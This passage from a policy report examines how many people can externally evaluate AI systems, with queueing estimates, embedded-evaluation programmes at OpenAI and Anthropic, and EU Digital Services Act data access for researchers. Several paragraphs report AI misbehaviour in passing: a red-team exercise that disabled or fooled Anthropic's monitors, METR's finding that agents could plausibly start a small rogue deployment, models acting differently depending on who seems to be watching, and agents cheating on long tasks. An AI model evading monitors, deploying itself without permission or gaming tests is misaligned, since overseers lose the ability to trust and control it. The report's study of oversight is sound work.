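The field scan provides a starting point for the wide total. If the people in its catalogue resembled those who answered the survey, about 160 of the 438 had taken part in an audit by 2022, and about 32 had done so as third parties. The field has grown since then. New York City, for instance, began to require independent audits of AI hiring tools in 2023. If the number of people has grown between two and ten times, the wide total would be roughly 320 to 1,600, including about 60 to 320 who have worked as third parties.

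Part-time work probably reduces the wide total even more than the narrow one. A journalist may audit one algorithm and then move on to another story, and a professor has students to teach. If each person spends a tenth of their time on audits, the wide total, after the same 10% deduction for double counting, is equivalent to between 29 and 144 full-time auditors. Some of these people work for the companies whose systems they audit, so less outside scrutiny is available than this range suggests.

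### Why one expert cannot replace another

Maurice Chiodo's rule that an audit team must match the development team role for role implies that these people are not interchangeable, so adding them together can also mislead. Suppose each audit needs four machine-learning engineers, a cybersecurity specialist and a biologist. A pool of 40 engineers, ten security specialists and two biologists has enough engineers for ten audits but can staff only two at once, and hiring more engineers would not raise that number.

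Specialist evaluators divide the work by type of risk. METR concentrates on the risks that AI will automate AI research and that models will pursue aims their developers did not intend. In October and November 2026, it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report, one on each risk. A review of the danger from biological weapons would need people with different training, such as those at SecureBio.

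METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring system illustrates how specialised a single task can be. A researcher played an AI agent trying to escape notice, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR then had to judge what this meant for real models. The monitors can read much of a model's reasoning, but they could not see the researcher's notes, which would have given the attack away almost immediately. METR therefore concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard. Someone who knew security but not how language models reason could easily have drawn a more alarming conclusion.

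Evaluators also need to know when a test result is misleading. In August 2026, Transluce found that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but Krywko reports that newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person. Chiodo thinks that evaluators should sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect to be watched. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use do not help anyone anticipate new problems. Evaluators who cannot judge this dispute may misread the result of a correctly run test.

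Most of the auditors in the 2022 survey had different skills from METR's engineers. They had examined systems used in social media, hiring, consumer goods, insurance and credit, and by state and local governments. In one of the best-known outside audits, the news organisation ProPublica analysed software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It found that the software wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white defendants. An engineer at METR might do this kind of audit badly, because it requires knowledge of the courts as well as statistics.

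Experienced auditors from other fields could do much of the compliance work in an Illinois audit, so a few frontier specialists could lead a larger team drawn from the wide group. Training could also produce more specialists, but that would take longer.

### Taking part and having control

Evaluators with deep access to frontier models work mainly in a few rich countries. Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects from between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. These ranged from benchmarks in African languages to a study of ultrasound scans.

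They analysed each project with a framework called PAAI, which stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access. Access concerns the terms on which evaluators can use these resources, and adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the local setting. Independence means being able to do all this and publish the results without anyone's approval.

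The two parts of power combine to give four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who designs the evaluation | Who controls the resources | African projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mainly outsiders | Outsiders | 4 |
| Dependent innovation | African team | Outsiders, or the project ran no models | 5 |
| Constrained independence | African team | African team, fully or in part | 3 |
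| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | None |

Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and neither was expensive. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu with about 20 grant-funded hours on powerful graphics processors. South African universities analysed more than 115,000 tweets in five languages with their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers.

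Lack of computing power does not explain every case. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona, where researchers did all the analysis on one ordinary graphics card. The African co-authors received credit for collecting images. By contrast, the African research community Masakhane designed its own test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six languages. But it relied on free credits from OpenAI to test OpenAI's models, and several co-authors worked for the company.

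None of the 12 projects reports access to an unreleased model or to the inner workings of a proprietary one, so they add no one to the narrow total. Many of the people involved do count toward the wide one.

To check whether these patterns were particular to Africa, Adan and colleagues also recorded who did what in the international network's three joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In the test of AI agents, four other institutes had a substantial role in the design, and Kenya's is the only one of them with no record of running models. Canada, a much richer country, has no record of running models in any of the three tests, so national income cannot fully explain who ran them. Both countries may have chosen their roles, but the published records do not show whether they did.

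Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their study is partly circular. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so evaluators who control their resources will score as more independent. But none of the teams that controlled only the design got beyond partial independence in these 12 projects, and that result was not guaranteed.

Having few evaluators in a region can also affect the quality of results. In the test of AI agents, the network used AI models to score the answers, and their scores differed from human reviewers' scores in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. In most risk categories, the scores differed most often for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and the Kenyan staff who could best spot errors in Kiswahili had to use scoring tools built by the lead institute. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division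 of work caused the errors.

They recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise. Kenya's AI Safety Institute already has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having its own computing power.

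## How staff turn into finished assessments, and which stage is slowest

The number of evaluators limits how much outside scrutiny is possible, but AI developers also affect how much gets done. An assessment usually has six stages. The evaluator and the developer agree on access. The evaluator then assigns staff, runs tests, interprets the results and publishes a report. Finally, the developer or a regulator decides how to respond.

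The stage that limits throughput, the number of assessments that evaluators finish in a given time, is the one that can handle the fewest assessments a year. It may not be the stage that takes the longest. If a company's lawyers spend two months reading a draft, the evaluators can work on something else in the meantime. The limiting stage is the one where more people or more time would raise output. In a hypothetical case, developers agree to 20 assessments a year, evaluators have the staff for eight, and company lawyers can review 15 reports. Only eight reports come out, and one more team of evaluators would raise that number, but more lawyers or more agreements would not.

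### From agreement to response

OpenAI's latest agreements indicate roughly how long the access stage can take. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The gap was just over nine weeks, though OpenAI may have spent part of it deciding what to offer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The protocols cover the scope of the work, a secure place to do it, disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts so that the parties need not draft such terms from scratch each time.

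The programme was narrower than Altman had promised, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers think it falls far short. Mowshowitz agrees, but praises OpenAI's choice of partners. Broader access would probably have taken longer to negotiate.

The evaluator then needs staff who are free to go. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, or roughly 100 person-weeks. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to control them or their successors. By comparison, METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic took three person-weeks. Charnock and colleagues expect this kind of work to strain evaluators more than developers, because few organisations are qualified to do it. Evaluators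 may have to move people from research or pre-release testing to staff it.

Developers may also have to vet visiting evaluators, issue them company laptops and provide supervised workspaces. Their engineers, lawyers and security staff stay involved throughout. A fixed period makes this easier to plan, but it can end while important questions are still open. Permanent evaluators avoid the repeated set-up and get to know the company's systems, but they are then unavailable to anyone else.

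Testing can overrun because evaluators often learn what to ask for only after they have started. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they planned to spend two days on site but spent six, partly to address limitations in earlier versions of their report. Analysis can also be delayed because evaluators can't just count successes. In some of METR's tests, AI agents that appeared to have completed long tasks had cheated.

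The company usually wants to see the findings before they are published. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has asked for time to fix problems before assessors make them public. This delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but the evaluator cannot shorten it by hiring. Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. They also want detailed public reports at least every quarter.

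A company's response can create more work for the evaluator. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about the dangers of automating AI research. It published its original review alongside an updated one that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised a further review if the final changes affected its opinion. One assessment can therefore take up staff time two or three times, which a count of finished reports would not show.

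### How waiting times grow

Suppose that requests for assessments reach a team at an average rate of λ per week, and that the team can finish μ per week. Its utilisation, the share of its capacity already in use, is

ρ = λ/μ

A team with utilisation below 1 can keep up in the long run. Requests still have to wait, because they arrive irregularly and some jobs overrun, and the team cannot save its idle weeks for later. In the simplest standard model, requests arrive at random, the length of a job varies widely, and one team takes the requests in order. The average wait before work begins is then

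average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × length of one job

This follows from the number of open requests, including the one the team is working on. Over a long period, that number rises from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it falls back. Requests arrive at rate λ, and the team finishes them at rate μ while it is working, so it has *n* + 1 open requests ρ times as often as it has *n*. The average number of open requests is therefore ρ/(1 − ρ). A new request waits for all of them, and each takes one job length on average. Even the job in progress has a full job length left on average, because in this model the time already spent on a job doesn't affect how much longer it will take.

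In an invented example, a single team that averages four weeks per assessment could finish 13 a year if it were never idle.

| Utilisation | Assessments finished per year | Average wait before work begins | Time to clear six extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | 4 weeks | 48 weeks |
| 80% | 10.4 | 16 weeks | 120 weeks |
| 95% | 12.4 | 76 weeks | 480 weeks |

Raising utilisation from 80% to 95% adds two assessments a year but makes the average wait almost five times as long. A manager who looks only at annual output would miss the longer wait.

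The last column assumes that six extra requests arrive together when the team has nothing else waiting. The time to clear them is the backlog divided by the spare capacity. At 80% utilisation, the team can finish 0.25 assessments a week and receives 0.2 requests, which leaves 0.05 to spare, so clearing the backlog takes 6 ÷ 0.05 = 120 weeks. The team spends only 24 of those weeks on the six extra requests and the other 96 on ordinary requests that keep arriving.

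Modest gains in speed can greatly shorten the wait for a busy team. If the team at 80% utilisation cut the average job from 4 weeks to 3.2, its utilisation would fall to 64% and the average wait from 16 weeks to less than six. A delay within a job, such as a week spent waiting for a password, has the opposite effect if the team can't use the time for other work.

Real assessments differ from this model. If every job took exactly four weeks, the average waits would halve, to 2, 8 and 38 weeks. If job lengths varied more than the model assumes, the waits would be longer. An evaluator can avoid much of the waiting by planning its assessments months ahead. A law that gives every developer the same starting date lengthens the waits, as Illinois's might in 2028.

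Requests wait less time when two teams share one list than when a single team works alone, because a new request can go to whichever team is free first. At 80% utilisation, with four-week jobs, the average wait drops from 16 weeks to about seven. This works only if both teams can do the job, and a biologist with a free month, for example, cannot take over a test of agent monitoring.

The model also describes long-run averages, which a team that starts with an empty list could take years to reach. At 95% utilisation, the field would change greatly before the average wait settled at 76 weeks. The figures are more useful as a warning about how quickly delays grow than as forecasts.

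Perhaps the most important difference is that developers don't have to wait. A company with a release date can launch its model untested, or give the evaluator one week for a four-week job. The queue then stays short, but assessments are missing or superficial. So an evaluator with no waiting list may still have far too little capacity.

Evaluators outside government can supply the equivalent of 8 to 68 full-time people, as estimated earlier. At the high end of that range, enacted US law and the companies' promises put utilisation across the field at 63% or less. The FRONTIER Act would raise it to at least 78%, not counting the voluntary work that evaluators also do. At the low end, utilisation would be far above 100%, and there would be no average wait because the queue would keep growing until people gave up asking.

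### What METR finished in thirteen weeks

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the best available evidence of how quickly an evaluator can assess several companies in depth. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it.

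The assessment window lasted four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the report nine weeks later, on 19 May. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. It sent them a courtesy draft one week before the planned publication date. The dates do not show how much of the nine weeks went to METR's analysis and how much to the companies' reviews, so they do not establish that publication was the slowest stage.

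METR assessed four companies in 13 weeks, which is a respectable pace. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and two rounds a year would give eight company assessments. Since 13 weeks is a quarter of a year, METR would have to start each round as soon as it finished the last to produce the quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend. The 13 weeks also exclude any negotiations before February and the work of building the tests.

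The report's design saved some time. METR assessed each company's use of AI as a whole rather than tying the exercise to a model release, so it could set its own schedule. The companies also had no right to approve the final report. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval, which can delay publication indefinitely.

METR gave up some control in return. Any company could withdraw without METR disclosing it, until that company had approved the use of its non-public information. All four companies appear in the report, but a late withdrawal would have left three company assessments instead of four after METR had done most of the work. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced the design, and says that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

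METR has not published how much staff time went into the report, but METR's headcount sets an upper bound. If all 35 people it employed that summer had worked only on the report for 13 weeks, they would have spent 455 person-weeks, or about 114 per company. The true figure must be lower, because METR also reviewed company risk assessments, studied the automation of AI research and released its testing software during the spring. The companies' staff also spent time on the process, which had no template, and METR thanked them for their "substantial effort".

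Evaluations that need less access are much more common. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* counted 449 reports on frontier models by governments, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, or about 11 a month. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its risks. Of the 519 evaluations it found, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so average about two per card, and the same outside organisations appear repeatedly.

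These counts cannot be added to METR's four assessments because they measure different things. An academic may write a paper about one weakness of a public chatbot, while METR examined four companies' most advanced models and how the companies oversaw them. There are many outside reports, but METR's four company assessments were the first at the depth of the Frontier Risk Report.

### How many staff other industries need

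In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) estimated how many people governments would need to audit advanced AI. They studied nine audit regimes, mostly in the United States, in fields including aviation, medical devices, accounting and nuclear plant cybersecurity. For seven, they worked out how many people at the responsible public body did audit work, then scaled those numbers to an industry the size of US generative AI in 2024, which had about $25 billion in revenue.

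| Audit regime | Audit staff at the public body | Staff after scaling to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft safety | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

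Public bodies that carry out audits themselves tend to have the most staff. Accounting needs few officials because private auditors check the accounts. Stein and colleagues conclude that if AI remains risky and a few companies dominate it, a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU would need hundreds of public audit staff. The previous section's estimate for three government bodies combined was 25 to 150 people with relevant experience.

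Stein and colleagues call their estimate a first, simplistic one. Revenue is a poor guide to how much auditing an industry needs, since one company with a dangerous model might need more auditing than a hundred companies with harmless ones. The nuclear figure is especially uncertain because it comes from fewer than 40 employees and a market worth well under $1 billion. The AI industry has grown since 2024, so the same method would now give higher numbers, though the auditing work needed may not have grown at the same rate.

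Their estimates for individual tasks in the audit of one AI model, or of a major update to one, are more useful for the stage model. If AI turns out to be high-risk, they expect standard benchmarks to occupy one to three people for a week. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists in areas such as biological weapons probe a model over a long period, and attempts to draw out a model's hidden abilities and tendencies would each occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. Judging all the evidence about the model would take another 3 to 20 people for a month. By these estimates, testing needs many more people than analysis, and extra staff would do the most good in testing.

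At four weeks to a month, the red-teaming and the search for hidden abilities would together take 80 to 800 person-weeks. A licensed assessor under the FRONTIER Act would have to do similar work. The earlier high estimate of demand allowed 120 person-weeks per assessment, which is close to the bottom of this range, and METR's company assessments each took fewer than 114. If the Act led to ten assessments a year, these two tasks alone would require 18 to 178 full-time people.

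The high end is doubtful. Stein and colleagues made these estimates in the first half of 2024, when the methods were even less settled than they are now, and a tenfold range suggests considerable doubt about what a thorough test would involve. Still, an assessment deep enough to satisfy a regulator could easily take several times as long as the ones evaluators have finished so far. A public body would also need spare capacity for sudden increases in demand, which Stein and colleagues suggest it could get by keeping a pool of accredited outside experts.

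### Whether access or follow-up matters more than staff

The main objection is that more evaluators would achieve little while developers decide what outsiders may see and can ignore what they find. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies hold the necessary data and largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing and what becomes public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements could fail in three ways: evaluators may lack access, they may have too few resources, or their findings may carry little weight in the company's decisions. More staff would solve only the lack of resources.

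The case for putting access first is strong. External evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may already have used the model internally for months. Many risks also depend on the company's controls, which an outsider cannot examine by sending the model questions. If ten more people tested the same final version, they would produce more reports but still wouldn't see the internal use or the controls. Apollo Research is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who does the evaluating.

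Limits on access can also be mistaken for a shortage of staff. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* found that outside evaluators often get little time as well as little information. A larger team can partly make up for a short deadline, for example by running tests in parallel, but not for missing records. When a developer sets a deadline of a few days, asking for more days is the easiest way to get more scrutiny.

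When OpenAI offered access through its pilots in November, four organisations signed up and Apollo Research could commit six people, so a lack of access had been holding back at least some work. This was a small test, though, and those six people were presumably doing other work before. If five large developers each wanted a team of six all year, they would need 30 full-time people, which is between about half and almost four times the non-government supply. Access is the limit as long as qualified evaluators are available and developers turn them away or show them only a finished model. Staff are likely to become the limit once several developers give access at the same time.

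Besides access, an evaluator needs a claim to test, a test that could prove the claim wrong, and enough expertise to notice if the test itself has failed. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considers how to ensure that promised access leads to useful results. Under Apollo Research's principles, evaluators would confirm or refute specific safety claims by developers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also treats evaluations as evidence for particular claims and addresses the tests' validity.

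Deeper access therefore increases the need for skilled people. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to judge whether today's methods for keeping models under control will still work on more capable ones. They think this would require expertise comparable to that of the developer's senior alignment researchers, who design those methods. A team without such expertise might have access to the training system for a year and learn little. Brookings' distinction matters most when the developer has granted access but the evaluator lacks the skill or time to use it.

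The objection about follow-up rests on better data. For the Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three colleagues extracted 1,120 findings from the 449 reports. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

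The 86% is probably higher than the share of findings that companies ignored. A company may fix a flaw quietly, discover it independently or decide that a public description would help attackers. Much can happen in private. When METR published its review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, it already knew which changes to expect. But even if the companies did act, the lack of public responses is a problem because outsiders cannot rely on an undocumented fix. Casper also co-wrote the papers on embedded assessments and expanding access, so the three papers are not independent of each other.

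It is less clear what the figure means for the number of evaluators. If companies respond to 14% of serious findings no matter how many they receive, twice as many findings would bring twice as many responses. Doubling the response rate would have the same effect and might cost less. If companies can deal with only a fixed number of outside findings a year, extra evaluators would only add to the backlog, and follow-up would be the limit. The Belfer Center's totals are compatible with either possibility. Telling them apart would require data on whether the response rate fell as the number of findings grew.

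Casper and colleagues want formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the fixes. Where serious findings are still unanswered, such rules would probably do more good than another round of tests. But evaluators would also have to check whether each fix worked. If that took only one person-week for each of the 154 findings, it would occupy three people for a little over a working year.

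## How researchers obtain platform data in the EU, and where requests wait

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to share data with researchers studying systemic risks. National authorities decide who gets access to non-public data, and by mid-September 2026 none had approved a request.

Paragraph 12 of the article covers data that is already public on the service, such as posts anyone can read. Researchers apply to the company, which must give them access without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, applicants must be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what their research needs. Academics and staff of nonprofit groups can both apply.

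Paragraphs 4 to 11 cover data that the company does not make public. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) gives internal documents and users' recommendation histories as examples. Applicants for this data must meet the conditions for public data, belong to a research organisation and promise to make their results publicly available free of charge. They can live outside the EU, but they must study risks within it. This route for vetted researchers opened only in late October 2025, when a supplementary regulation, the delegated act, took effect.

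### Which AI systems the law reaches

Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, and in late 2025 none of them was a chatbot. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a commentary by researchers involved in an 18-month pilot of the vetted route, describes large language models such as ChatGPT and Grok as a regulatory blind spot.

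On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, with duties that apply by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The law firm Slaughter and May counts 28 designated services. Peers (2026) mentions no later additions in *Digital Services Act*, an overview updated on 18 October, so ChatGPT appears to be the only designated chatbot.

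It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many people use ChatGPT without searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, interprets the decision as covering information retrieval but not conversation. However, OpenAI must also assess the risks of "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function may count as one. They also argue that the model's design and training affect which sources ChatGPT selects and cites, so researchers studying its search results could reasonably ask about the model's design and training too.

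Public data will probably be less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private. A researcher who wants to know how often ChatGPT gives teenagers dangerous advice would need OpenAI's records, and so would have to go through vetting.

The law also covers AI features inside designated services. In the week the vetted route opened, AlgorithmWatch asked for Google's internal data on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary, and Google is the only company with a full record of this.

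Article 40 does not cover chatbots that the Commission has not designated, software that employers use to screen job applicants, or models that a developer uses only internally. For example, it would not have helped METR investigate whether AI agents at four developers could escape control.

### The path of a vetted request

The delegated act and the law itself set these stages and limits:

| Stage | Who does the work | Time limit | What can hold it up |
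|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Researchers and their university's legal, security and data-protection staff | None | Missing documents; not knowing what data the company has |
| Vetting | Coordinator in the platform's country, sometimes after a first assessment in the researchers' own | 80 working days from submission, which the coordinator can extend | Repeated questions; one authority handles most platforms |
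| Reasoned request | The same coordinator | Within the same 80 days | Deciding how to keep the data secure |
| Platform's reply | The platform | 15 days | A request for changes, or a legal appeal |
| Ruling on changes | The same coordinator | 15 days | Mediation |
| Access | The platform and the researchers | Set in the reasoned request | Contracts and a secure place to work |

The stages with fixed time limits take about 20 weeks if there are no extensions, mediation or appeal. The coordinator has 16 of those weeks, and the rest are for the platform's reply and the ruling on it.

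Applicants have to say exactly which data they want, although they can't see what the company holds. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but in notes on a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, Bruns describes the catalogues as underdeveloped and superficial. The law also doesn't define "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies take advantage of this by reducing the term to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. A researcher who wants to read internal moderation guidelines may first have to show that the guidelines count as data.

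An application also requires a lot of work from the university. The team whose TikTok request failed wrote for the DSA Observatory that they had treated it like a grant application and should have treated it as a legal procedure run by their institutions. They recommend involving data-protection, security and legal officers from the start. When researchers come from several universities, the universities may need contracts that settle who is liable if data leaks. Each platform also requires its own application, so comparing five platforms requires five applications.

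Researchers in the EU can apply directly to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which always makes the decision. They can also apply to the coordinator in their own country, which forwards the application with a non-binding opinion. For 15 of the 25 services designated by September 2025, the deciding coordinator was Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). ChatGPT will probably add to the regulator's work, because OpenAI publishes its reports under the Digital Services Act through an Irish company.

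The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, asks EU researchers to apply in their home country first because it expects so many applications. Applying at home can cause language problems, because the regulator's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* states that it assesses documents only in English or Irish. The TikTok team had applied in the Netherlands, and researchers who worked full-time at two universities failed to prove their status because some of the team's documents were in neither language.

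After approving an application, a coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request that specifies the data and how the researchers will use it securely. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would expose confidential information such as trade secrets, but it must then suggest an alternative (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025, *Regulating pressing systemic risks*). Commercial concerns are not supposed to be an automatic reason for refusal, though they can justify tighter security. The platform can also propose mediation, but the coordinator doesn't have to take part and can end it.

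According to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a platform that believes the researchers are not entitled to any data may have to appeal under Ireland's Broadcasting Act as soon as it receives the request. The law firm expects case law to develop quickly. For the first few researchers, an appeal could easily take longer than all the other stages combined.

If the request stands, the platform either transfers the data or lets the researchers analyse it in a secure processing environment, a protected system from which they can't remove the data. Only 39% of the researchers in the Irish survey had access to such a system. The coordinator monitors the project and can withdraw access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions.

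The rules are strict because vetted researchers may handle personal data about large numbers of people. Even the TikTok team thought the data was sensitive enough to justify a heavy burden of proof.

### The first eleven months

Between March and June 2024, Halil and colleagues asked the coordinators of all 27 member states for data on how seven platforms moderated illegal content. They obtained no meaningful data. One authority replied that a request in a foreign language would violate its country's procedural law. The delegated act did not exist yet, which partly excuses the authorities.

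Coordinators received 49 applications, mainly for social media data, between the opening of the official portal and 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Common subjects were illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The Commission said the applications were still being assessed, although Ireland had refused the TikTok request in February.

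In the latest available report, dated 16 September, Bruns wrote that coordinators had still not approved any requests. On 4 September, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access to investigate Google. AlgorithmWatch itself describes a request for data, and Vermeulen and Lemoine's account is consistent with Bruns's only if they meant that request.

The TikTok team waited 114 days for its refusal. If Ireland had instead approved the request and TikTok had asked for changes, the two 15-day limits would have ended on 21 March 2026. Almost six months after that date, no application had reached the reasoned request stage. The stages that depend on the platforms were therefore untested, and all the delay so far has come from preparing and vetting applications.

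Some of the delay was avoidable. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the Irish guidance for applicants on 20 February, the day after the TikTok refusal and almost four months after the portal opened. The first applicants had to work out the requirements themselves. Coordinators also go through several rounds of questions with researchers before considering approval.

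### How much demand Ireland expected

Between March and May 2025, Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers, most of them at universities. The 103 who planned to apply during the first year expected to file 602 applications in total, 448 of them in the first six months. Of those 448, they expected 317 to be about services with their EU base in Ireland, which included the seven services they most wanted to study.

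Coordinators across the EU received only 49 applications in almost seven months, about a ninth of the number expected in six. The regulator had distributed the survey through research networks and warned that its figures were only indicative. People who reply to a survey about data access are probably more interested in it than most researchers. Some may also have waited for guidance, as the TikTok team later advised, or been unable to pay for the work.

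If vetting an application takes one official two weeks in total, which is only a guess, the 317 applications expected in Ireland would have needed 634 person-weeks, or about 24 full-time people for six months. Even if all 49 actual applications had gone to Ireland, they would have needed only 98 person-weeks, or about four people over the same period.

The number of applications alone therefore doesn't explain the lack of approvals. Either each application took far more work than this, or officials spent much of their time setting up a new procedure. Coimisiún na Meán has a dedicated vetting team staffed with academics, but it also had to write its guidance and agree on common methods with other coordinators. These tasks should take less time once the first few cases have set a pattern. If applications then rose to the level in the survey, a shortage of staff could start to limit approvals.

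Seiling and colleagues want governments to fund the coordinators properly, and see Ireland as a potential bottleneck. Funding coordinators in other countries would help only partly, because a Dutch or German official can improve an application but can't approve one for a platform based in Ireland.

### The funding circle

Researchers in the Irish survey most often named getting secure and stable funding as an obstacle (58%), followed by the application process (47%) and compliance requirements (45%). Some also feared legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying large platforms (43%).

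Only 16% had full funding for their planned applications, and 21% had none. Another 20% were still arranging funding or would receive it only if they got the data. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* calls this last problem circular, because grants require access to data and seeking access requires money.

Before paying for a study, a funder has good reason to ask whether the researchers will get the data. But applying for the data takes months of preparation, help from lawyers and security specialists, and perhaps a secure computing system. An established institute can cover these costs from its general budget, but a doctoral student or a small nonprofit usually cannot. The commentary concludes that this circular dependence between funding and data access puts early-career and poorly funded researchers at a disadvantage. It probably also narrows the range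 of questions researchers ask, since the institutes that can afford to apply will choose the topics.

Researchers who win a grant first can run out of money while they wait for data. A team that began a two-year grant on the day the portal opened would have used up 44% of its time by 16 September 2026 without receiving any vetted data. Funders would risk less if they paid a small grant for the application and the rest on approval. GESIS now advises applicants, which may save some of them from having to learn the procedure alone.

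### Public data and the decision against X

Researchers can request public data without going through the coordinators, but the company handles the applications. In the Irish survey, 27 researchers had used a platform's own access programme. Two received all the data they asked for, 16 received part of it and nine received none. Seiling and colleagues report inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data during the first year.

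X was the first company the Commission punished over this. X ended free academic access in 2023 and then charged around $42,000 a month for its top level of data access, a price that Halil and colleagues consider very expensive for most publicly funded researchers. In July 2024 the Commission reached the preliminary view that X was failing to give researchers its public data. In December 2025 it confirmed this in its first non-compliance decision under the act and fined X €120 million. The fine also covered X's paid blue checkmarks and its advertising archive.

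Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the Commission found X had restrictive rules on who could apply, took too long to review applications and imposed tight quotas on data. The Commission also found that X blocked researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping (using software to copy it from the site). X had few staff to handle requests, which also limited outside scrutiny.

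The decision will probably affect other platforms, because it sets out how the Commission interprets paragraph 12. A company can't use high prices to restrict research, refuse people because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping in its terms of service. The Commission also rejected X's narrow definition of systemic risk, which should allow a wider range of studies.

X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan to correct the problems. The Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released a document about the case and presented the decision as secret censorship. Early in 2026, AlgorithmWatch also complained that X had blocked its research into nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images.

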